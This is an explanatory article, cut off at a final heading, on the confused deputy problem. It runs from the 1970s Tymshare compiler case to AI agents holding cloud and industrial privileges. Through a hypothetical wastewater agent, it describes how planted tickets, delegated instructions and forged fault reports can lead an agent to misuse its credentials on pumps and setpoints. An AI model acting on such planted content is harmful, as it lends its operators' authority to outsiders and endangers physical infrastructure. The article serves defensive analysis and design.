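# The confused deputy problem for obedient AI agents holding infrastructure privileges

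## What a confused deputy is

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Authority, or privilege, means what a program may do to files, accounts, servers or machines. The person who tricks the program doesn't have to steal a password or break into it, because the program does its usual job with its own valid rights, on a target that person chose.

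The idea is decades older than AI agents. It matters for them because companies now give language models privileged access to cloud systems and industrial equipment, and let the same models read tickets, documents, logs and sensor data that outsiders can influence. Such an agent can try to do exactly what its operators want and still use their authority for someone else. A case from the 1970s shows most of the problem and is simple enough to follow in full.

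### The compiler at Tymshare

*The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 article by Norm Hardy, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute. The compiler was in a system directory named SYSX. Customers could also give it the name of a file where it would write debugging output.

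Tymshare's engineers then extended the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file named STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own home directory.

SYSX held the company's billing information too, in a file named BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file for writing, and the operating system did so because the compiler had its licence. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them. Hardy speaks of a crime but doesn't give the user's motive, and an honest mistake with the file name would have done the same damage.

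The operating system allowed the write because it checked the rights of the program making the request, and the compiler had the right to write in SYSX. The request did not record that the file name had come from a customer without that right.

Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the debugging output either. That code was meant to write output where the user wanted it, and it was correct when its programmer finished it. It became a vulnerability later, when the engineers added the licence for a good reason, even though nobody had changed the code. To notice the problem, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file, and Hardy adds that even then it is not clear what they should have done. The same can happen whenever someone gives a new credential to a program that already works.

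In Hardy's account, the underlying fault is that the compiler acted with authority from two sources. The user who ran it lent it their authority, and Tymshare gave it a second authority through the licence. The compiler was meant to use the licence when writing statistics and the user's rights when writing debugging output, but it could not tell the operating system which of the two a given request relied on.

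### Repairs that fail or do not generalise

The obvious repair, having the compiler check the output file name, works poorly because it puts a second, cruder copy of the access rules inside the compiler, where it goes out of date. Refusing every file outside the user's own directory would block users who had good reasons to send output elsewhere. The programmer could not have written a check for names in SYSX, because that name did not exist when the output code was written, and the check would also block anyone with proper access to SYSX who might want output there. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and someone would have to revise the compiler every time a new one appeared.

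Changing the operating system's rules went no better. Hardy reports that every clause allowing a new category of file access opened security holes in previously secure programs, while every new restriction broke legitimate programs. When he last wrote out the full conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Tymshare eventually added a system call (a request a program makes to the operating system) to "switch hats", which let the compiler select one of its two authorities before each request. If it selected the user's authority and then tried to open BILL for debugging output, the request would fail, as it should. This fixed the compiler's problem, but some of Tymshare's applications needed more than two authorities, the system had kinds of authority unrelated to files, and the changes could not be confined to one part of the system. Hardy still believed that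 a program must be able to specify whose authority it is using, and he looked for a design in which programs would do this naturally.

### Access lists, ambient authority and capabilities

Most systems, then and now, keep an access list for each object naming who may use it, and check each requester against that list. Hardy leaves it to the reader to show that access lists do not solve the compiler problem. They fail because the compiler has to be on the list for STAT, where it writes statistics, so when a user names STAT as the debugging file, the system allows the write. *ACLs Don't* (2009), a paper from HP Laboratories, explains why in general. A system using access lists cannot make correct access decisions once more than two parties interact, because information it needs is lost as one message leads to another. At Tymshare, the lost information was that the user had picked the file.

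The compiler had what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority. Such authority applies to everything a program does, without the program specifying which right it is using or for whom. When a program opens a file on Unix, for example, it gives the file's name but presents no particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails. Miller and colleagues compare this to a building whose doors have no keys and open for anyone entitled to pass. A messenger who carried a parcel to whatever room a stranger named would never notice that the doors were opening because of the messenger's own entitlement.

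Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, describes the principle of complete mediation, which requires a check of authority on every access to every object. They add that this implies a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Tymshare's operating system checked the request for BILL, but it identified the compiler as the source, when the user had chosen the file.

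The other principle is least privilege, which means giving a program only the authority its task needs. How much this would have helped depends on the version of the story. In Hardy's version, the compiler did not need access to BILL and could write to it only because the licence covered a whole directory. A licence for STAT alone would have protected the billing records, though the user could still have ruined STAT, which Hardy notes also needs protection. In the simpler version told by Miller and colleagues and in UT Austin's lecture slides, *The Confused Deputy*, the compiler has the right to write to BILL because it records charges there. Least privilege would not have protected BILL in that case, because the compiler needs the right that the user misuses. As Miller and colleagues put it, the compiler has only the access it should have and uses it for the wrong purpose. Least privilege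 limits the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy can still be confused about the authority it keeps.

Hardy's own solution was the capability. In security, a capability is an unforgeable reference that both names an object and permits its use. (The word never refers here to what an AI model is able to do.) With capabilities, the compiler would work as follows:

1. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a capability for STAT, and the compiler uses that one when it writes statistics.
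2. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the output file, in place of a file name.
3. The compiler writes the debugging output through the capability it got from the user.

A user without permission to write to BILL cannot give the compiler a capability for it. Knowing the file's name does not help, because the compiler no longer accepts names. UT Austin's slides show how ordinary Unix can approximate this with file descriptors, the handles a program receives for files that are already open. A small launcher program with little authority of its own opens the debugging file and passes the open descriptor to the compiler. If the user asked for BILL, the launcher would fail to open it, and the compiler would never be involved.

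At Tymshare, one party designated the file and another party's authority opened it. A capability fixes this by combining designation and authority, so whoever picks the target must also supply the right to use it. Bad programming can still bring the confusion back. Miller and colleagues give the example of a program that holds several keys and tries each one until a door opens. Rajani, Garg and Rezk also prove, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, that capabilities cannot prevent every attack of this type.

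MITRE's *CWE-441*, the entry for confused deputies in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, notes that most flaws that need an active attacker could be seen as confused deputies, since the vulnerable program already has the authority the attacker wants. The term would explain very little if used that widely, but the entry also gives a narrower test. The go-between must have different access from the requester, the requester must be unable to reach the target directly, and the requester must be able to craft a request that the go-between does not intend to pass on for it. The compiler meets all three conditions, and they apply to AI agents with little adjustment.

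### The same pattern on the web and in the cloud

In cross-site request forgery, a person who has logged in to a bank's website also visits a hostile page, which makes the browser send the bank a request. The browser automatically attaches the cookie that marks the person as logged in, and the bank obeys. Zeller and Felten's *Cross-Site Request Forgeries* (2008) describes such a flaw at ING Direct, since repaired, through which an attacker could move money out of customers' accounts. The weakness still ranked third in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* describes a related problem in cloud computing. A monitoring firm has permission to enter many customers' accounts, one customer gives the firm the identifier of another customer's access role, and the firm then acts on the wrong account. The remedy is an "external ID" that the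 firm assigns to each customer and attaches to its requests, so that the account can refuse a request made for somebody else. A survey by the security firm Praetorian, *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*, found that 37% of 90 vendors had not implemented the external ID correctly.

### The parts of an AI agent

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article from a security company, directly compares AI agents to Hardy's compiler and predicts that they will multiply confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". Understanding the comparison requires knowing how an agent is built.

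An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading input and calling tools to carry out a task. The model takes in text and data and produces only text, so it cannot restart a server or open a valve by itself. Ordinary software runs around the model and gives it a context at each step, which is all the text and data available to it when it chooses what to do next. The model may respond with a tool call, a request containing a tool's name and argument values, such as the restart tool and the name of a server. The software executes the call, adds the result to the context, and starts the loop again.

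Suppose a company has an agent investigate why its payment service is slow. The model's context starts with the company's standing instructions and the text of a customer's complaint. The model's first tool call adds the service's log, whose contents visitors to the service can influence. Its second restarts a server. The company is the agent's principal, a person or organisation whose instructions the agent is meant to follow. The complaint and the log are untrusted content, meaning anything in the context that someone other than a principal could have written or influenced. All of this text reaches the model through the same channel, and an attacker who plants text there for the agent to act on is attempting an indirect prompt injection.

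The remaining part is the credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that prove to another system that the agent may act. The surrounding software can hold these and attach them to tool calls, so the model need not see them. The receiving system might be a cloud provider's control service or part of operational technology (OT), the computers that monitor or control physical processes such as pumps, valves and power equipment. It receives a valid request from the agent's account and checks what that account may do. If the agent uses one credential for every call, it has ambient authority, just as the compiler did, and the receiving system has no record of whose words in the context led to the call.

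## How an AI agent with credentials becomes a confused deputy

In a hypothetical example, a water utility runs an AI agent for its wastewater pump stations. At each station, sewage collects in an underground well, and a pump starts when the sewage reaches a setpoint, a level stored in the station's controller. If someone raises the setpoint too far, the well overflows before the pump starts. The agent reads maintenance tickets, PDF manuals from pump vendors and readings from level sensors. It has permission to start pumps and change setpoints.

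The utility's duty operator may also change setpoints. A repair contractor may log in and give the agent tasks, but may not change setpoints. Members of the public have no accounts, but fault reports they submit on the utility's website become tickets.

### One cycle of the agent

1. The operator asks the agent to deal with the morning's tickets for Station 4. The software around the model puts this task into the context, after the utility's standing instructions.
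2. The model produces a tool call to fetch the tickets, and the software executes it. One of the tickets came from the public website.
3. The software adds the tickets to the context, which already holds the operator's request and the earlier tool call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same accumulation in a coding agent, where each new prompt includes the earlier messages and tool calls.
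4. The model processes the whole context and produces another tool call, which contains the name of the setpoint tool, the station number and a new level.
5. The software sends the call to the station's controller with the agent's credential. The controller checks that the agent's account may change setpoints, and makes the change.

At step 3, the origin of each text is still available, so the software can label the ticket as outside content because it fetched it from a known place. The label may or may not make a difference at step 4. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ordinary model gives a token the same embedding in instructions and in data, so the model has to infer the token's role from the surrounding text.

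Developers add role tags to mark which text came from the user and which came from a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these tags. They wrapped identical web text in different tags and trained a classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal activity. Then they applied the classifier to text whose style didn't match its tag. It mostly classified text that sounded like a user's as a user's, even inside a tag for tool output. A model could therefore give a ticket written like an operator's order the same authority as a real order, even if the ticket is correctly tagged.

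The origin has no effect at step 5 because the controller checks only the agent's account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap in most kinds of credential now in use. A credential can prove which program is calling without proving which person or task the call is for.

### A formal account

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the choice at step 4 as

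$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's next action, $f$ is the language model, $p$ is the user's prompt, $Tr_{t-1}$ is the history of earlier actions and their results, and $M_t$ is memory that lasts between sessions. The symbol $\sim$ means that the agent samples its action from the probabilities the model gives to the possible actions. The operator's request is in $p$ and the tickets are in $Tr_{t-1}$. Both are inputs to the same function, and nothing in the formula prevents the model from treating a ticket as a source of instructions as well as facts.

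Permissions are in a separate set, $R$, of pairs $(s, s')$ in which $s$ may access or influence $s'$. Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy as an agent that accesses a target when

$$(user, target) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (agent, target) \in R.$$

In their example, an employee asks the agent for everyone's salary and gets the list, because the agent has administrative access to a personnel database that the employee isn't allowed to open.

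Suppose the contractor logs in and asks the agent to raise Station 4's pump setpoint so that the pump stays off during a repair. $R$ contains the pair (agent, setpoint) but not (contractor, setpoint), so if the agent makes the change, it is a confused deputy. The contractor doesn't need to deceive anyone and may have a good reason for the request. The model can make this error because $R$ is not an input to $f$. Unless the utility describes its permissions in the context, the model has no information about what the contractor is allowed to do, and even then the description is only more text for the model to weigh.

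### A user with too few rights, and an outsider with none

In the earlier example, the operator asked the agent to deal with the tickets. Suppose the text of the ticket from the public website leads the agent to raise the setpoint. The requesting user is the operator, and (operator, setpoint) is in $R$, so Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy isn't met. They class the event as indirect prompt injection, which in their framework requires that the instruction came from an unauthenticated source and that the action does not serve the user's task.

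Other definitions cover different cases. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy as occurring when a party without a privilege sends a request to a deputy that has it, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. The pump-station event fits this definition if the ticket's writer counts as the requester. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the confused deputy by injected content alone, which includes the ticket but excludes the contractor. Both cases fit the general sense of the term, since the agent uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

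The two cases need different defences, because a defence that stops one can miss the other. Checking whether the requesting user may change setpoints stops the contractor but not the ticket, because in the ticket's case the requesting user is the operator, who has that right. A perfect detector of planted instructions would catch the ticket but not the contractor, who planted none. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) makes a related point about the history of the web, where deciding who may do what remained hard after developers had a reliable fix for injected database commands.

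Users often want the agent to follow some outside instructions, so it can't simply ignore them all. For example, the operator might ask the agent to configure a new pump as the vendor's manual specifies. The right setpoint then comes from a PDF whose writers have no account at the utility. Siu and colleagues discuss an equivalent case, in which a user asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website and therefore wants it to use the oven temperature from an unauthenticated page. They therefore allow an outside source to direct an action if the action serves the user's task.

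This exception is hard to state correctly. Siu and colleagues also describe a recipe page that tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment methods to use. They call this a violation, even though paying for the ingredients serves the task. Yet their full formula allows an unauthenticated source whenever the action serves the task, and it separately requires every action to serve the task. The condition on sources therefore never rules out an action that the other requirement would allow, and the payment instruction passes it. Another part of the formula could still rule out the instruction, because whoever supplied a value in a tool call must have permission to influence the system that receives it. This requirement resembles the question of who chose the file name at Tymshare. Applied to the manual, it means someone at the utility must decide beforehand whether a vendor may influence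 setpoints, and at which stations.

Applying any such rule also requires information that current systems lack. Siu and colleagues assume "oracle functions" that identify which inputs caused an action, where each input came from and whether the action serves the task. They present these functions as specifications, and regard the first as an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. How to obtain the information a defence needs is still mostly unsolved.

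### Prompt injection and SQL injection

In September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the term "prompt injection", by analogy with SQL injection. Riley Goodside had already shown that a passage submitted to the language model GPT-3 for translation could make the model follow instructions in the passage instead of translating it. An earlier name, "command injection", did not last, according to *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026).

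SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. An attacker can use SQL injection when a website inserts a visitor's input into a command, for instance to look up a username. The attacker enters characters that end the username and begin a new command, which the database executes. Parameterised queries prevent this because the programmer fixes the structure of the command first, leaving a slot for the username, and whatever the visitor enters can only fill that slot.

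Willison hoped model providers would offer something similar, with one input for instructions and another for data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the current architecture of language models.

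In these early cases the attacker typed directly into the application. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker's text reaches a model working for somebody else. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools, and warned that models connected to other software would become "vulnerable gatekeepers" to it. The pump-station agent is in this position.

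In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two had become dangerous. A parameterised query can enforce the distinction between commands and values because a database processes them differently. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and has no inherent distinction to enforce. Developers who expect an equivalent safeguard for prompts will therefore build systems that depend on a fix that may never come.

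David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". On this view, engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only make misuse less likely and less harmful. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes the difference to natural language lacking a formal grammar like SQL's, which lets a parser separate commands from values.

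### Does next-token prediction rule out a reliable boundary?

The practical advice is sound, but next-token prediction is a weak reason for it, because the phrase describes only what a model outputs. A model that predicts tokens could still respond differently to the same sentence from an operator and from a ticket if its input reliably marked the source and it were trained to use the mark.

Zverev and colleagues built models along these lines with a method called ASIDE, which applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every token that the surrounding software has classed as data. The word "raise" then has one embedding in an instruction and another in a ticket, and the ticket's writer can't change which one the model receives. They compared these models with ordinary ones that had text markers around instructions and data. One score measured how well a model follows an unrelated instruction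 placed among its instructions while ignoring the same instruction in its data. ASIDE raised this score by between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Some attacks still succeeded. On one benchmark, a planted instruction made the output violate the original one in 28.1% of trials, down from 45.6%. The models were small and had no training against attacks, so better results may be possible. The results do show that a next-token predictor's design affects how well it separates instructions from data.

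Two recent papers offer proofs that a perfect boundary between commands and data is impossible. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that if a system separates the two using only the content of the text and the model's own computation, some attacker-written text will make it treat data as a command "with non-zero probability". This condition is easy to meet, because a model that samples its output normally gives at least a tiny probability to every possible output, including a harmful tool call that nobody has asked for. Bhattarai and Vu say that training can reduce attacks in practice, and deny only that it can give a deterministic guarantee.

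Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put a formula on the problem. Suppose an observer sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and has to guess whether the text was trusted, with both equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of trusted and untrusted text are. It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. The error is zero only when there is no overlap.

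The same words appear in instructions and in data, so overlap is certain for single tokens. Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap also exists for the representations that matter, which the model computes from the whole context. They argue that this assumption is realistic, but it contains much of what a sceptic would dispute. The formula also permits very low error rates. With $TV = 0.999998$, the best observer is wrong once in a million times.

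Their definition of security is also an odd fit for the pump station. It requires that a model's decisions about tools depend on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. A model that obeyed every planted instruction, however encoded, would satisfy the definition.

So the proofs rule out a guarantee under certain conditions, but they don't show how good a learned boundary could become. The evidence that current models have a poor boundary is experimental, such as Ye and colleagues' finding that style can outweigh tags, and it covers only models trained so far. David C is mostly careful about this, writing that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated, but the argument about next tokens doesn't support his stronger statement that the risk in language models can't be mitigated.

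For a utility, though, the lack of a guarantee is serious even if the boundary is good. An attacker can keep looking for unusual text that the model gets wrong, and an average error rate on ordinary text doesn't measure that risk. If each planted ticket independently has a one in a thousand chance of working, an attacker who submits 700 of them has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

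The limit also applies to the model, but not necessarily to the system around it. Pant and colleagues exclude from their theorem any design where a mechanism outside the model decides whether to allow a tool call. Hardy's remedy, capabilities, was of this kind because it worked without making the compiler better at recognising suspicious file names. An "inherently confusable" model can be part of a system that blocks some of its tool calls, so David C recommends safeguards that don't rely on a language model.

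### What differs from Hardy's compiler

Surapani and colleagues identify three differences between agents and the original operating-system case, and each makes the repair harder.

An agent's choice is probabilistic. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time someone gave it that name, so an engineer could reproduce the fault and confirm the fix. The pump-station agent might ignore a planted ticket in a hundred tests and act on it in the next, or act on a slightly reworded version. Testing only estimates how often the agent fails on the texts the testers thought of.

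Authority is also spread over several systems. At Tymshare, one operating system handled the whole request, but at the utility, the ticket system records who wrote the ticket, the login service records the operator, and the controller has only the agent's credential. More of this context can be lost when agents pass work to each other. Surapani and colleagues describe a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and text in one message asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the task was read-only, and the payment service receives a valid credential and pays. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers language models especially prone to this, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt.

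The form of the request also differs. Tymshare's customer needed an account and entered the dangerous file name in a field meant for file names, so the engineers at least knew which value came from the customer. Someone who writes a ticket needs no account with the agent, and any sentence in the ticket can affect any value in any later tool call. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM agents security duality* that the text doesn't have to contain an instruction, since false evidence in a log or a sensor reading can also influence what an agent does.

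These differences complicate Hardy's own solution, capabilities, which depends on whoever picks the target also supplying the right to use it. An operator who asks the agent to deal with the morning's tickets doesn't pick a target; the agent picks the station and setpoint after reading the tickets. The operator's request expresses a goal, not a limit that software could check, as Surapani and colleagues observe of a similar request. If the utility gives the agent capabilities for every setpoint it might need, the agent will again be choosing among its own rights based on text that outsiders can write.

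## Why faithful obedience leaves an agent open to misuse

One response to these difficulties is to make the agent follow its operator's wishes more faithfully. The utility's operator never wanted a member of the public to choose Station 4's setpoint, so an agent that really served the operator would presumably not let that happen. This works against some attacks but not others, because an agent has to find out what its operator wants, and outsiders can affect what it finds. The argument has five premises:

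1. An agent that serves its operator's intent must do more than carry out the literal request, because the request leaves out much of what the operator wants.
2. The agent learns the rest from its surroundings, such as tickets, manuals, logs and sensor readings.
3. People who are not its principals can write to those surroundings or influence them.
4. The agent cannot always tell a false item there from a true one.
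5. The agent has the authority to act on what it concludes.

If all five hold, someone with no authority over the pumps can sometimes get a faithful agent to use its authority on their behalf. The argument shows only that this is possible, and finding out how often it happens requires experiments.

### Testing the premises

Developers openly accept the first premise. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which announced a revision of its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI argues that models must understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, so that they can use good judgment in situations the instructions don't cover. Some products already depend on this. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents whose users give them goals and set limits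 on what they may do on their own. The request to deal with the morning's tickets is such a goal. The premise fails for an agent with a complete instruction, such as starting a certain pump at six every morning, but a timer can carry out that instruction without an agent.

The alternative to the second premise is to ask the operator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that under the new version, the model should seek clarification as needed. Asking works well for preferences, such as how much risk of an overflow the utility will accept, because the operator knows them. It works less well for facts, because an operator in a distant control room knows the state of Station 4 mainly from the same tickets and sensors the agent uses. An operator who has to answer questions about every ticket also gains little by delegating them.

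How far the third premise holds depends on the deployment. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists webpages, PDFs, emails, tickets and code repositories among the content an outside attacker may control. The utility could keep public tickets out of the agent's context, and the premise would then fail for tickets, but the agent would no longer learn about leaks from the residents who saw them.

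The fourth premise matters most for the question of obedience. Suppose a ticket reports loud gurgling whenever Station 4's pump starts. This can mean that the pump is starting with too little sewage in the well and drawing in air, which damages it, and a higher setpoint would cure that. On one morning the report is true. On another, somebody has invented it, and a higher setpoint would make the well overflow. If everything else in the context is identical, the model receives the same input on both mornings, so it raises the setpoint with the same probability, $q$. The operator wants the change on the first morning but not on the second, so

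$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{true report}) = 1 - q, \qquad P(\text{error} \mid \text{false report}) = q.$$

The two error rates add up to 1 for any value of $q$. Perfect knowledge of the operator's wishes would not change this, because those wishes are the same on both mornings. The agent lacks a fact about the well, which a reading from the level sensor could supply. The two contexts would then differ. The premise therefore holds where the agent has no independent evidence, or where the attacker can falsify that evidence too. Attackers have good reason to pick claims that the agent can't check.

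The fifth premise is a design decision. If the agent could only recommend a setpoint, a false ticket would produce bad advice, and the operator would have a chance to notice.

None of these premises is peculiar to obedient agents. An agent that ignored orders and acted on excellent values of its own would still have to learn about the well from tickets and sensors, so obedience neither creates this weakness nor removes it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, lists "mistaken beliefs" and limited understanding of context, alongside flawed values, as reasons why current models can behave harmfully.

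### Three kinds of planted content

What an attacker writes can enter this process in different ways:

- A bare command tells the agent to do something that its operator has not asked for. An example is a public ticket that simply orders the agent to raise the setpoint at Station 4.
- A delegated instruction is one that the operator has in effect told the agent to follow. The operator says "do what the ticket says", and the ticket asks for a higher setpoint during a repair.
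- A false fact makes a harmful action look like what the operator wants. The invented report of gurgling is an example, and it need not mention the setpoint at all.

An attacker can combine these, for instance by adding a false reason to a command. The distinction is still useful because greater faithfulness affects each differently.

### Would a more faithful agent ignore the stranger?

A critic can object that this kind of misuse comes from a failure to obey, not from obedience. The operator does not want strangers commanding the pumps, so an agent that acts on a stranger's command is disobeying its operator. On this view, the agent has failed to follow its operator's intent, and such misuse should become rarer as developers build agents that follow intent better.

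The critic is right about bare commands. The operator's request doesn't call for obeying the ticket, so an agent that understood the request and recognised where the ticket came from would ignore the order. Recognising the source is difficult, since Ye and colleagues found that models can mistake text written in a user's style for a user's words, but developers have made models better at it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already scored so well on commonly used robustness tests that the tests could no longer reveal much. OpenAI still wanted a stronger test, so it trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses before wider release.

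The objection covers only part of the problem with delegated instructions. An operator who says "do what the ticket says" does want the agent to follow someone else's instructions, within limits that nobody has written down. A faithful agent can infer some of these limits. It can guess that the operator meant repairs and not new passwords for the control system, and it should stop and ask before applying an extreme setpoint. Within the limits, though, a malicious request may match an honest one word for word. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a particular file, which could be ordinary cleanup or destruction of data, depending on who gave the instruction and what the user was trying to achieve.

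People also can't delegate authority they don't have, regardless of what anyone wants. The repair contractor who requested a new setpoint had no authority to change it, and so couldn't authorize the agent to do so, whether by naming the change directly or by telling the agent to follow a ticket.

The objection fails when an attacker supplies false facts. The ticket about gurgling contains no command for the agent to ignore. The agent raises the setpoint because its operator wants undamaged pumps, and a less faithful agent might well have left it unchanged. Faithfulness can even help the attacker, who can predict what a faithful agent will do by knowing what it will believe. Experiments test how easily this works in practice by planting false diagnoses where an agent looks for the cause of a fault.

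Because the operator also wants the agent not to be fooled, a faithful agent would check the ticket against the level sensor before changing anything. Checking makes the agent safer, but if the station's only sensor is broken, even the most conscientious agent can't tell a true report from a false one. Checking also gets harder as the agent's own conclusions accumulate. Siu and colleagues point out that a violation at one step corrupts the context for later ones. Once the agent has recorded that the pump is drawing in air, a second false report will seem to confirm the first.

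### Why refusing harmful requests helps little

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. This works best when the harm is visible in the request itself, as when somebody asks for help making a weapon. Restarting a pump, however, is routine for the utility. Suppose a protective switch has turned a pump off because of a blockage, and a ticket reports that a crew has cleared it. If the report is false, the restart may burn out the motor, even though the same tool call would be justified if the report were true. Siu and colleagues therefore treat security as a relation between an action and its context, not as a property of the action. A filter that blocked every request to delete a file would stop routine cleanup as well as data destruction.

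Some simple arithmetic shows why routine actions are attractive to an attacker. Let $p$ be the probability that a report is true, $L$ the loss from ignoring a true report, and $C$ the loss from acting on a false one. Acting has the lower expected loss when

$$pL > (1-p)C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

Suppose leaving a repaired pump off causes an overflow costing $20,000, while trying to restart a blocked one usually costs $1,000 in wear. The agent should then restart the pump if the report of the repair is more than about 5% likely to be true. An agent that reasons well on its operator's behalf will therefore act on quite weak evidence, because an overflow costs far more than a failed restart usually does.

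An attacker can make both estimates wrong. The agent may think nine in ten reports are true because careless mistakes are rare, but that rate is of little use when someone has forged the report. The attacker can also wait for a storm, when the station has no spare pump and burning out the motor might cost $200,000. The threshold would then be about 91%, and even a report with a 90% chance of being true would not justify the restart. An agent that does not know about the missing spare will still use the ordinary figure.

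Refusal helps with actions that are harmful in nearly any context, such as raising a setpoint above the rim of the well. A fixed limit on setpoints would stop that too, but neither measure prevents harmful actions within the normal range.

### What an agent loses by distrusting everything

An agent could resist all three kinds of planted content by ignoring anything an outsider might have written, but the utility would then be paying for an agent that couldn't use the tickets it was meant to handle. In the ordinary case above, where nine in ten reports are true, ignoring every report would cost an average of $18,000 per report, compared with $100 for acting on every one.

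Distrusting only instructions rejects less legitimate input, but it still rejects some. Siu and colleagues criticise definitions that count any prompt inside a document or email as an attack, because an authorised user may have put it there for the agent to follow. A detector using such a definition would reject the utility's own maintenance checklist, which consists of instructions.

Attackers can also exploit blanket distrust. Someone who wants the agent to miss a genuine alarm could add crude fake commands to the document containing it, and an agent that discards entire documents when they look suspicious would discard the alarm too.

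A more selective policy would let an outsider's report trigger an inspection but require evidence from another source before the agent changes anything. After receiving the gurgling ticket, the agent would read the level sensor and the pump's electric current, and would change the setpoint only if those readings agreed with the ticket. This policy keeps much of the value of public reports, but it doesn't help when a fact has only one source, and it works only to the extent that the second source is independent of the first.

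### A human employee with a false work order

People fall for the same trick. Suppose a technician with keys to every pump station receives a forged work order, drives to Station 4 and raises the setpoint. The technician is loyal and has broken no rule, but has used real authority on behalf of someone who had none. A more loyal technician would have done the same. A sensible employer would change the procedure, for example by having staff call the control room before unusual jobs or by requiring a second signature. The same reasoning applies to agents, and is a reason to look for remedies outside the model.

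The comparison also weakens any claim that an agent must be impossible to deceive before anyone can use it, since utilities have always relied on people who can be deceived. It matters more whether the procedures that contain those people's mistakes would also contain an agent's, and there are several reasons to doubt that they would.

A technician who arrives at the station may notice that the well is nearly full, which the forger could not easily have hidden. The agent has only its context, and an attacker may be able to write to much of it.

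The drive to Station 4 also gives a colleague time to question the order, whereas an agent can change the setpoints at every station within seconds of reading a ticket. Speed can also help the defender. If the utility has built it to do so, an agent can compare a report with dozens of readings that a busy technician would never look up.

Using copies of the same model at many utilities makes simultaneous failures more likely. Suppose a forged order has a one in ten chance of deceiving a technician, and the forger sends it to twenty utilities. If the technicians judge independently, it will deceive about two of them on average, and the chance that it deceives all twenty is one in $10^{20}$. Twenty utilities running the same model might also average two failures per attempt, but the failures would cluster, since wording that works on one copy is likely to work on many others. The average loss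 could be the same, but failure at all twenty would be far more likely. Random sampling and different local instructions would weaken this correlation without removing it. However, a developer who finds the flaw can correct all the copies together.

The largest difference between deceiving a technician and deceiving an agent may be that an attacker can keep trying with the agent. A technician who spots a forgery will probably remember it and warn others. An agent that starts each task with a fresh context has no memory of earlier attempts unless the software around it keeps a record. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang describe adaptive attackers, who submit many queries and refine them based on the responses. If the model is publicly available, an attacker could do much of this on a private copy, where the utility would see nothing. Forgers of work orders could not rehearse on the same technician thousands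 of times. OpenAI has shown with GPT-Red that a model can take over the search for weaknesses, in that case to help defenders.

### What developers' published rules say

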